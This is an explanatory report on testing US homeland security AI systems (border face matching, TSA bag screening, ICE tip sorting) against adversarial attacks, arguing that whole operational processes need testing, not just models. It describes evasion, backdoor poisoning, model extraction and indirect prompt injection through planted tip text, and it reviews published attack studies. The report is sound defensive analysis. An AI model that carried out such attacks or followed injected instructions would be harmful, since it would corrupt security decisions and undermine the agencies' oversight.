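# Assessing whether homeland security systems are susceptible to adversarial AI attacks: testing operational processes as well as models

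## What is being assessed: AI models inside homeland security processes

Homeland security agencies use machine-learning models, programs that learn a task from examples, to check identities at borders, search baggage, monitor stretches of border and sort case files. An adversarial AI attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a model err, leak information or act for the attacker. For example, a traveller might wear a mask so that a face-matching camera identifies them as somebody else. Whether the attack succeeds depends on the model, the camera, the software behind it and the officer in the booth, including what that officer does when the machine finds no match. Assessing susceptibility means estimating the probability that an attempted attack makes the whole process fail, given a stated description of the attacker.

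In the United States, most of these processes belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Within DHS, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects travellers at ports of entry, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers and their bags, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) enforces immigration law inside the country. The department's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, examined the problem in a 2023 study, *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Threats*. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, describes the study in *Partner AI Publications* as introducing the concepts and exploring future threats, risks and mitigations to help DHS develop a "risk-informed approach".

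The directorate organised a workshop of nearly the same name in June 2023 with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute. It drew more than 80 experts from the federal government, the research community, the European Union and Japan, according to *Workshops Convene on Complex Homeland Security Challenges* (2023) from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). A week earlier, at a DHS research summit, PNNL's Nell Byler had presented work on how well models that combine several kinds of image withstand natural and adversarial corruption. That work was on models, whereas Oak Ridge's centre for AI security now offers "end-to-end" assessments because "AI security is more than model testing", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

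### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

Officials use "adversarial AI" and similar phrases to mean both attacks on AI systems and adversaries' use of AI. Bastian (2022), in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a briefing from the Army Cyber Institute, applies the term to methods that degrade, deny, deceive or manipulate AI systems. Dimitri Kusnezov, who headed the Science and Technology Directorate at the time of the workshop, told an audience later that year, "I worry a lot about the adversarial side of AI." He then spoke of adversaries who use AI to undermine democratic institutions, the news site MeriTalk reported. DHS (2021), commenting to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise wrote of the "potential adversarial use of AI" against the homeland.

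The second meaning, attacks that use AI as a tool, is a large and growing problem of its own. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes a June 2026 incident in which an attacker set several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. The target could have been any computer. Later DHS guidelines for critical infrastructure treat the two meanings separately. SoS-VO's *DHS Publishes Guidelines and Report to Secure Critical Infrastructure* summarises the guidelines as covering attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in design and implementation.

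An incident can be both an attack that uses AI and an attack on AI, as when someone submits a deepfake, a synthetic likeness of another person, to a face-matching service. An assessor of that service classifies attacks by their target, so the deepfake counts as an adversarial AI attack, but an AI-written phishing email to a CBP clerk does not.

### One traveller, four levels

*Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure*, the final rule DHS issued in October 2025 to let it photograph all foreign nationals on entry and exit, describes how face matching works at the border. Before a flight arrives, CBP uses the passenger list to gather photographs the government already holds of those on board, from passports, visas, immigration applications and earlier inspections. CBP's Traveler Verification Service turns each photograph into a template, a numerical summary of the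 face, and stores the templates as a gallery for that flight. When a traveller arrives, a camera takes their picture, and the service makes a template from it and searches the gallery for a match.

When the service finds a match, it retrieves the traveller's record, so the officer no longer has to scan the passport. The officer then decides whether to admit the person. When the service finds no match, the officer can examine the travel document by hand or take fingerprints, since every inspection booth has a fingerprint reader. US citizens may decline the photograph and have their passports examined instead. If the technology breaks down, staff process travellers manually, and DHS records the journey without biometric confirmation.

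An assessor can examine this arrangement at four levels.

| Level | What it comprises | At the port of entry | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained component that turns an input into a score, label, text or action | The face-matching algorithm | The algorithm pairs an impostor's face with another person's template |
| AI-enabled system | The model with its sensors, data pipeline, software, settings and user interface | Camera, gallery, cloud service, matching threshold, officer's display | The gallery holds the wrong photograph for a traveller |
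| Operational process | The sequence of steps by people and machines, fallbacks included | Photograph, match, interview, document and fingerprint checks, manual processing | The officer accepts the match and admits the impostor |
| Mission | The result the process exists to secure | Admissible people enter, each under their own identity | A person whom the law bars from entry is in the country under another name |

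An error at one level may not carry over to the next. The algorithm may match the faces of two different people, but the officer may notice that the record describes a man thirty years older. Still, the several fallbacks offer less protection against an impostor than one might expect. DHS provides for manual review when the system fails to match a traveller. A false match looks to the officer like any other match and does not trigger this review, so the interview is the main remaining check.

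DHS reports that the technology matches travellers at a rate above 98 percent, citing tests by NIST and its own internal analysis. This rate describes ordinary travel, so an airport can use it to estimate roughly how many passengers will need a manual check, but it does not measure how often a determined impostor would get past the camera or the officer.

CBP also uses the same matching service in quite different processes. At departure gates, there is usually no CBP officer present. Airline or airport staff run the boarding, and some airlines accept the face match in place of a boarding pass. A failed match sends a notification to the mobile device of a CBP enforcement team, which may not respond. The departure process also focuses more on confirming that people have left. DHS estimated that about 854,000 air and sea visitors due to depart in fiscal year 2022 had overstayed. At land crossings,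 there is no passenger list for pedestrians, and CBP compares the live picture with the traveller's own document where it can. The model therefore needs at least three process assessments, because a good result at the arrivals booth may not hold at the departure gate.

### Where DHS uses machine learning

Federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 entries in the inventory DHS released in January 2026, including 86 in law enforcement. CBP had 83 entries in all, and ICE had 51. Figures in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) put the number of active uses at 205, of which DHS classed 51 as high-impact. The inventory shows the range of uses but is not complete. DHS's inspector general once counted 66 uses that the department had left out.

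Under federal policy, AI is labelled high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. The label therefore depends on how staff use the output, so the same algorithm could be high-impact in one office but not in another.

Face matching is the most prominent use. DHS lists CBP's traveller verification as deployed and high-impact. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* notes that the systems do both one-to-one verification (checking whether a person matches their document) and one-to-many identification (searching a gallery for a person's face). Since May 2025, CBP and ICE have also had Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to compare faces and fingerprints with agency records.

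At airport checkpoints, TSA applies machine learning to X-ray and computed tomography (CT) images; CT combines many X-ray views of a bag. *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), a paper the United States presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), describes an algorithm that detects prohibited items in carry-on property and lets officers "focus on alarmed bags". The bags that raise no alarm matter at least as much to an assessor, because a successful attack would leave a prohibited item in one of them. Assessors need to study the checkpoint itself to learn how closely anyone examines those bags, because testing the algorithm won't show this.

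Surveillance towers help monitor the land border. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol AI Is Always Watching* (2024) that for more than twenty years the plan had been for ground sensors to point a camera at whatever triggered them, but it never seemed to work. The defence company Anduril then introduced towers whose software points the camera and detects, identifies and tracks objects.

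Other models work on records and text. From 2019, ICE used the "Hurricane Score" to rate, on a scale of one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. ICE has since retired it, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), which covers the inventory's July 2026 revision. Meanwhile, the use of language models has spread. ICE uses commercial ones, through the software company Palantir, to review and categorise tips. TSA's Answer Engine, which went live in June 2026, is a chatbot that gives front-line staff procedures and regulations on their mobile devices. Its wrong answers affect passengers only if an officer acts on them. It was the only use that DHS raised to high-impact in the July revision.

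### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's standard vocabulary for these attacks. It classifies an attack by the stage at which it takes place and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models, which output a label or a number, it distinguishes three goals: stopping the system from working (availability), making it produce the wrong output (integrity), and extracting information from it (privacy).

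An evasion attack takes place after training, and the attacker changes only the model's input. Researchers usually pose this as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker seeks the smallest change δ to an input x that makes the model f give the desired output t, so that f(x + δ) = t. The change may be digital, such as altered pixels in an image file, or physical, such as something stuck to an object in view of the camera. Farrell (2023), in *Evasion Attacks*, a Sandia National Laboratories brief for the Science and Technology Directorate, explains that small changes are attractive because the attacker must get the desired output without raising an alarm.

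Criminals have mostly not used optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me, which several state unemployment agencies used, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. Showing a biometric sensor something false in this way is called a presentation attack. The figure covers attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Federal prosecutors later described a New Jersey man who used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Vassilev and colleagues also recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring to make them. At a port of entry, the corresponding attack is an impostor's disguise,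 but it has to fool an officer at close range as well as the camera.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training examples, or tampers with the model's parameters directly, and the resulting errors appear once the model is in use. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to make an error when it encounters a particular pattern, then presents that pattern later. The model may otherwise behave normally, so ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to find the backdoor. TSA is piloting synthetic baggage images to train detection algorithms because labelled images of real threats are scarce. A hypothetical attacker who corrupted these images might leave an algorithm unable to recognise one kind of item. TSA works with equipment manufacturers and outside developers, so an assessor would have to ask who can change the training data at each of them.

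In a privacy attack, an attacker who studies a model's responses may infer whether a given person's data was in the training set (membership inference), rebuild some of that data (reconstruction), or learn general facts about the data as a whole (property inference). Another type of privacy attack, model extraction, targets the model itself. If an outsider had been able to submit invented cases to a risk-scoring tool such as the Hurricane Score and see the ratings, they could have worked out which details lowered a score. Attackers often use extraction to prepare for evasion, which may harm the agency more than the extraction itself.

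Prompt injection is an attack on language models. The attacker places instructions in text that the model processes, and the model follows them instead of its operator's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker never uses the system but leaves the text where the model will process it. ICE's tip processing is an obvious place to look for this, since members of the public write the material that the model categorises. A tip could contain wording designed to have it filed as unimportant, or to have another tip marked urgent. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. Its effect at ICE would depend on what the tool can access and on whether anyone reads the tips it ranks low.

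An attack on availability at the border can compromise security as well as interrupt service, because it moves travellers onto the manual route, where they pass without biometric confirmation. Whether it compromises security depends on how well staff check documents by eye with a queue in front of them.

### What the attacker knows

Testers need to report the attacker's level of access with every result, because an attack that works for the model's designer may be useless to an outsider. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard white-box tests as a way to examine the worst case and black-box attacks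 as the most practical.

Black-box attackers learn by trying inputs, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. That many attempts are easy to make against an open online service but hard to make in person at an inspection booth. However, an attacker can also develop the attack on a substitute model, since attacks on one model often work on another. An assessor who counts only the attempts possible at the booth will therefore underestimate attackers who have access to a similar product.

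The machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no equivalent of the proofs that show parts of modern cryptography to be secure under stated conditions. Most defences are used because they appeared to work, and stronger attacks have defeated many of them. The evidence about a given system therefore has to come largely from testing it.

Those tests also have to cover more than the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional cyberattacks on the surrounding platform to other taxonomies, which is sensible for a vocabulary but risky for an assessment. For an attacker who already has a way into the network, a conventional cyberattack is often more practical than a mathematical attack on the model, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). At the port of entry, an intruder who replaced one photograph in the gallery would obtain a false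 match even though the algorithm was working correctly.

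## Why a model test does not settle whether the process is safe

Suppose a laboratory tests the face-matching algorithm from the arrivals booth and finds that a certain disguise produces a false match half the time. An impostor in that disguise does not therefore have an even chance of entering the country. They must first reach the camera under the identity they want to claim, and afterwards they must get past the officer. For one attempt along one attack path (the steps an attacker must complete, from gaining access to causing a failure), the chance of success is a product of three probabilities:

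**Susceptibility = P(D) × P(E | D) × P(M | D, E)**

D is the event that the attack reaches the model, E that the model errs, and M that the rest of the process misses the error. The vertical bar means "given". A test of the model alone estimates only the middle factor in susceptibility, the probability that the model errs given that the attack reaches it. Risk also depends on how often attackers try and how much harm a failure does, so the expected loss in a year is the number of attempts times susceptibility times the loss per failure. A later section puts numbers into this formula to compare fixes.

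The last factor concerns an officer facing an impostor whom the machine has just accepted. The officers' ordinary error rate at comparing faces is not a substitute, because it describes people working unaided. The officer sees the match on the display, which may sway their judgement, and a mask that fools the camera may also fool the officer. Sometimes the model's output determines whether an officer checks at all. If officers open only the bags that raise an alarm, the last factor is close to 1 for a wrongly cleared bag, however skilled the officers are.

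An attack that fools the model can also help the defender. A large printed pattern that confuses a detector looks odd on a vehicle, so a guard may notice that vehicle more readily than one without the pattern.

Machines that check each other have the same problem. The RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had three kinds of sensor, and two of them failed to identify the woman, who was walking her bicycle across the road. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. Nobody was attacking the car, but anyone who had multiplied the sensors' separate failure rates, as if they failed independently,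 would have greatly underestimated how likely this combination was.

### How a model test can overstate the danger

In the RAND study, Zhang and colleagues examined whether an enemy could hide a valuable asset from US military image recognition. In their scenario, software searches camera images, radar images and intercepted communications, and people review only what it flags. They assumed that the enemy had to alter the physical object or the transmitted signal. An enemy already inside the military network could tamper with the images directly, but could also do more destructive things.

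The first step was an ordinary model test of a small image classifier. The classifier was 73 percent accurate on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 8 percent when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18 percent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. By this measure, keeping the design and training data secret gave the defender little protection.

With full knowledge of three object detectors, the researchers designed printed patches to confuse them. In digital trials, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. For the field test, the researchers attached the patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The patches stopped working once the drone was above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. At realistic surveillance distances, a patch might have to be the size of a football field.

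The researchers added that even a patch with a 99 percent success rate would let the software identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough to track it. That figure is an average, and the patch's failures may cluster, leaving longer gaps between identifications at some angles. The field test also had a weak baseline, because none of the detectors had been trained on a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

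For radar, the team simulated small metal reflectors placed on vehicles. A standard detection score fell from 57 to 32 percent, then recovered to 56 percent after the team retrained the model on such images. The reflectors also show up as bright spots, which could prompt someone to look more closely.

The audio test compared a sophisticated attack with crude ones. A speaker-identification system recognised 82 percent of voice clips. A well-known adversarial attack reduced this to 70 percent, adding static reduced it to 56 percent, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the crude methods, because the adversarial attack was designed to defeat transcription software. Zhang and colleagues also noted that a newer attack had worked over the air in 70 to 100 percent of laboratory trials, and judged that audio attacks might be approaching operational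 use.

The study concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to defence systems than academic research implied. It did not test decoys, which create false alarms. Its strongest evidence also depends on the attacker's object being far from the sensor, so it applies better to aerial border surveillance than to face cameras or baggage scanners, where the object is close and the agency controls the lighting and angle.

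### From the detector to the car

Research on driving allows a more direct comparison because researchers can measure the same attack's effect on both the detector and the vehicle's behaviour. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs from detectors. They filmed the altered signs along a real road, measured how often each detector found them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software.

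The most effective attack hid the stop sign from the detector it targeted 71 percent of the time on average, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, in ten trials at each speed. The tracking software keeps a sign in memory after a few detections and drops it only after several misses in a row, and the attacks were weak at the distances where the car had to decide to brake.

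The 71 percent figure was partly an artefact of how it was calculated. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest the detector could not find even an unaltered sign. Those five bands were still counted as complete successes for the attack.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole car. They focused on the range between where the detector first detects a sign and where it is too late to brake.

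| Detector | Average success against the detector, before and after redesign | Simulated runs past the stop line after redesign (none before) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71% → 88% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53% → 70% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41% → 62% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 had a lower average score than the original attack on YOLO v2, yet it usually made the car run the sign at 30 miles per hour and above. An assessor who ranked the two attacks by model score would have put them in the wrong order.

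The original system's safety was also easily lost. When the researchers made the car brake more gently at 35 miles per hour, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20 percent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 percent with another. A published attack that hides pedestrians caused collisions in about 47 percent of simulated runs on average, without any redesign. A process that stays safe despite one kind of model error may therefore not stay safe with another, and changing a setting elsewhere in the system can remove the protection.

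### Attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign recognition. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test and found that such results rarely carry over from one car to another. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, they tried three published attacks on four recent car models, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. They developed each attack on publicly available detectors, as an outsider would have to.

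Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks transferred between research models. The other two combinations worked on every run. Both were stop-sign attacks on the same car, and one used an attack with a reported transfer rate of only 18.9 percent, so the published model score understated the danger to that car's owner.

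Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to memory. They showed each car a sign for a second or so, covered it for up to a minute, then drove past. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could register it, whereas a fake sign has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability *x* in each of *m* independent intervals, the chances are:

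- hiding a real sign: *x*^*m*
- making a fake sign appear: 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

With *x* at 50 percent and five intervals, hiding succeeds about 3 percent of the time and the fake sign about 97 percent. The model score is the same in both cases. Successive intervals are unlikely to be fully independent, which would narrow the gap, but the fake sign would still succeed more often.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The test conditions may also have mattered. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park, which gave each car about 20 seconds to detect a sign that it would pass in about five seconds at 25 miles per hour. If their explanation of memory is right, the slower speed made the sign harder to hide than it would be on a road.

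The same asymmetry could arise at a border tower whose software follows objects over time. An intruder would have to stay hidden throughout the crossing, but someone using a decoy to draw agents away might need to trigger only one convincing detection.

Online services have also proved harder to attack than the literature suggested. Recent papers had reported success rates above 95 percent with few queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks run directly on commercial cloud services were less effective, and attributes this to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

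### How a model test can understate the danger

Later work on Gmail shows the opposite error. Gmail first compares an attachment with the signatures of known malware. It then identifies the file type, partly with a model called Magika, and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as PDF. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika but not the scanners. By changing 13 bytes of a file, they made Magika misidentify its type in 90 percent of cases, which would send the file to the wrong scanner.

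The researchers, who had Gmail's permission and sent files only to themselves, showed that malware could get through the entire pipeline this way. The 90 percent figure applies to Magika, and they did not give a comparable rate for the pipeline. They assumed that the malware was new enough to pass the signature check. Even so, an assessor who tested only the malware scanners would have found nothing wrong with them and missed the attack.

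Homeland security processes also use routing models, which can look too minor to test. The software that categorises tips for ICE, for example, makes no decisions about anyone's case, but it may affect which tips an agent reads first.

The Gmail attack relied on gradients, calculations of how each small change to an input alters the model's output. Criminals may not use such methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found no incident involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. In their study of a phishing-page detector, described earlier, the attackers used simple, decades-old tricks.

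Apruzzese and colleagues examined only phishing pages about which the detector had been uncertain. The detector would have confidently classified a highly effective adversarial page as harmless, so the page would never have reached manual review. The researchers accept that they cannot prove that real attackers don't use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for software that detects network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese's work and adds no new search for incidents.

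Attackers choose the easiest route to their goal, and the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort involved. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing and used no adversarial algorithms. An attacker also has to get past the rest of the system. Facebook's spam detector has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and the early layers block high-volume attacks before they reach the most sophisticated models.

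Surrounding software can equally be the way in. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, which the previous section cited on conventional cyberattacks, traces the routes through an AI system's life:

- **Data and preprocessing.** Many organisations buy data or take it from public sources, so an attacker can corrupt it at the supplier. A change to the settings that rescale sensor readings can distort every input while the model stays intact.
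- **Model files and software packages.** In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face, some able to run an attacker's code when a developer loaded them. In late 2022, an impostor package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, stole data from the machines that installed it.
- **Compression and updates.** Developers often shrink a model to fit a phone or a camera. Academic work has shown that an attacker can plant behaviour that appears only after this step, so a clean result for the full-size model may not hold for the version in the field.

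None of these routes requires the attacker to find a weakness in what the model has learned. Some, such as swapping a photograph in the border gallery, work even if the model makes no error. For such a route, the middle factor becomes the chance that the AI-enabled system as a whole gives the wrong result, and a robustness test of the algorithm does not help to estimate that chance.

An attacker might also go through staff, for example by deceiving or bribing an airline employee at a departure gate. The attack surface of an AI-enabled system includes the people who work with it and every part of its supply chain, according to MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from the non-profit that runs several federal research centres.

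### Red-teaming a model and red-teaming a system

Red-teaming means having a group play the attacker to find weaknesses. In AI, it now often means searching for inputs that make a language model misbehave. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) call this micro-level red-teaming and contrast it with macro-level red-teaming, which examines the whole system from the decision to build it through to its retirement. They argue that current practice concentrates too much on models. The 2025 threat survey likewise found that most red-teaming frameworks centre on the model.

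A team red-teaming the tip-sorting software at the model level would write tips and see which ones the software misfiles. A team working at the system level would also ask who can change the categories, what happens to tips marked unimportant, whether anyone reviews a sample of them, and whether the agency needs a language model for the job at all. Majumdar and colleagues want lawyers, managers and specialists in the field on the team because engineers alone would miss some of these questions.

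System-level red-teaming is good at finding attack paths but does not necessarily measure them. Much of it consists of reviewing designs and challenging assumptions, which can be done without running an attack. Estimating the last factor in the formula requires a process test in which real staff face the attack. The findings also cover only what the team examined. MITRE says red-teaming makes a system "safer" in the areas investigated, but not generically "safe".

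### From robustness scores to expected damage

Developers often report robustness as the share of inputs for which an attack succeeds when it may change the input only up to a fixed limit. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, explain why this number does not convert directly into operational risk. They define risk as the probability of damage times its cost, and split the probability in two:

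P(damage) = P(attack succeeds) × P(nobody detects it | attack succeeds)

These terms correspond to the second and third factors of susceptibility. Delivery is not among them, so the result applies to an attacker who can already reach the model.

A robustness score treats every change below a set limit as invisible and every change above it as certain to be noticed. The choice of limit can change which model looks safer. In an experiment on 200 small images, Klemenc and Trittenbach compared several models trained to resist attack. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, attacks succeeded against 16 percent of images for Engstrom-Robust and 20 percent for Rice-Overfit. At 8 steps, the order reversed, with attacks succeeding against 48 percent for Engstrom-Robust and 42 percent for Rice-Overfit. A buyer can't choose between the two without knowing how large a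 change would escape notice, which depends on the reviewer.

Their alternative is to measure how the chance that a reviewer misses a change varies with the size of the change. For each test input, the assessor finds the smallest change that fools the model and looks up the chance that a reviewer would miss a change of that size. The average of these chances over all inputs, counting zero where no attack worked, estimates the probability of damage. The assessor needs to measure reviewers' miss rates only once for each application and can then reuse them for every candidate model.

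The paper's own experiment had no human reviewers. It used a curve derived from the models' average sensitivity instead, so the resulting scores can rank models but do not give real probabilities of damage. The method also assumes that detection depends on the size of the change and not on which model is in use. This is reasonable for an office that checks uploaded pictures without seeing the model's result. It is harder to justify at an inspection booth, where the officer sees the match result and a change such as a wig has no meaningful size in pixels.

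Even a correct probability of damage would not account for how attackers respond to defenses. If an agency hardens its face-matching algorithm, the algorithm becomes less susceptible, but impostors may turn to forged documents or to a port that does not use it.

### What a model test can still establish

Model tests cost less and are easier to repeat than attacks staged in the field. In the stop-sign study, each detection rate came from at least 400 video frames. The tests on commercial cars were limited to three runs per combination because more than 30 runs would have been impractical outdoors. An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

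Model tests also find worst cases that field trials would probably miss. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Many of them made standard attacks fail by obscuring the gradients those attacks rely on, but left the underlying weakness in place. The researchers got around seven of the nine with attacks adapted to the defence. A covert checkpoint test using tricks smugglers already know would not have exposed these weaknesses.

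The Gmail study may be the strongest example of the value of component testing. Nasr and colleagues found the weak component, developed a defence and tested it against a highly resourced attacker, who then needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. Google put the defended model into service. Nasr and colleagues aimed to make the component harder to attack until it was no longer the weakest link, and a model test can show progress towards that. They did not claim to have solved the problem of adversarial examples.

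A model test can also put an upper limit on susceptibility, because an attack that depends on a model error can't succeed more often than that error occurs. If the best available attack produces a false match in 2 percent of attempts, at most 2 percent of those attempts can succeed, however inattentive the officers are. The agency may then reasonably spend its testing budget elsewhere.

The ceiling holds only under three conditions. First, the tested model must be the one in use, with the same compression and settings, because results can differ between models. The attack with an 18.9 percent transfer rate between research models, for example, worked every time on one commercial car. Second, the tester must count errors per attempt, since a fake sign that fools the model in few video frames may still fool the car on most approaches. Third, the attacks in the test must be at least as strong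 as those the agency will face, and the 2018 results show how easily a developer can wrongly believe they are. A later section covers how to run component tests that come closer to meeting these conditions.

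## Who has to assess, and what the public record shows

To estimate how often an attack would defeat a whole process, a tester needs access to the model and the staff who use it, and enough independence to report a bad result. The component that runs a process, such as CBP or TSA, controls access to its own staff and data, but its managers also want the process to keep running. Outside auditors are freer to criticise, but they mostly review policies and records, apart from the covert checkpoint tests covered in a later section.

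The rules specific to AI come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. The memorandum, which officials usually call M-25-21, requires every agency to have a Chief AI Officer and sets minimum practices for high-impact AI.

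### Who can order or carry out a test

| Body | What it can do | Independent of the programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Component that owns the process | Test its own system and staff, bring in outside testers, accept the remaining risk | No |
| Chief AI Officer | Set the procedure for deciding which uses are high-impact, oversee compliance, grant and revoke waivers | Partly: outside the component, but part of DHS management |
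| Science and Technology Directorate, including its Transportation Security Laboratory | Test equipment and systems for components | Partly: separate from the component, but part of DHS |
| Inspector General | Audit DHS programmes and recommend changes | Yes, although the office sits within DHS |
| GAO | Audit programmes for Congress and recommend changes | Yes, and outside the executive branch |
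| Congress | Request audits, question officials, control funding, require tests by law | Yes |

Under M-25-21, officials at the "lowest appropriate level" assess the risks of an AI use and decide whether to accept them. OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the mission. These officials know the process well and have to deal with its failures, but a bad test result may force them to delay or cancel their own projects. As a check, someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments. The reviewer does not have to run tests, and the memorandum does not give the reviewer power to block the decision.

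The Chief AI Officer must both promote and police the use of AI. In 2025, Antoine McCord was both Chief AI Officer and chief information officer at DHS, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). OMB allows one person to hold both posts. It also requires large agencies to have an AI governance board, chaired by an official at deputy-secretary level and including members from the cybersecurity, privacy and civil rights offices.

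The Science and Technology Directorate has more testing experience. With NIST, it ran the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstrations in Maryland, which tested how well commercial systems authenticate identity documents and match faces. The results were mixed, although face recognition had improved significantly, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Evaluates Emerging Tech for Combating Identity Fraud*. The Transportation Security Laboratory in New Jersey tests explosives detection equipment for TSA. In both cases, the testers examine products without the officers who would use them.

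The Inspector General and GAO can examine a programme even if its managers object, but neither can order changes. Congress can ask them to examine a particular system. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reported that the Inspector General had begun an audit, at lawmakers' request, of whether TSA's biometric screening improves security while protecting privacy. A congressional request also led to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which counted 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Auditors could test only a small share of these uses, so the agencies themselves have to do most of the testing.

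### What M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI

Agencies must do seven things for each high-impact use:

- Test it before deployment in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes", and plan how to reduce the risks.
- Complete an impact assessment that covers its purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, with a signature from the official who accepts the risk.
- Monitor it in use for harm to its performance and security.
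- Train its operators and assess them periodically.
- Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Offer the people it affects a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

None of these specifically requires an adversarial test or a process test. Vought's memorandum lists adversarial evasion and manipulation among the factors that can create risk, and gives the example of someone deliberately inducing an AI to misclassify an input, but it does not require testing for either.

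The first practice comes closest, because the real-world outcome at a port of entry includes the officer's decision. An agency could still read it as a call for accuracy tests in realistic conditions. CBP could measure match rates for ordinary travellers at a working booth and document the results without sending an impostor through. If the agency has no access to the vendor's code, model or data, it may query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and collect the results, in which case the vendor tests its own product.

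Another gap is that the memorandum's rules apply only to the functions that use AI, while other federal policy governs the rest of the information system. Agencies also review AI risk separately from the security authorisation that every federal information system needs. Both sets of reviewers could miss an attack such as the swapped gallery photograph, because the security reviewers might not consider the effect of a false match at the booth, and the AI reviewers might assume that the gallery is secure. The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system.

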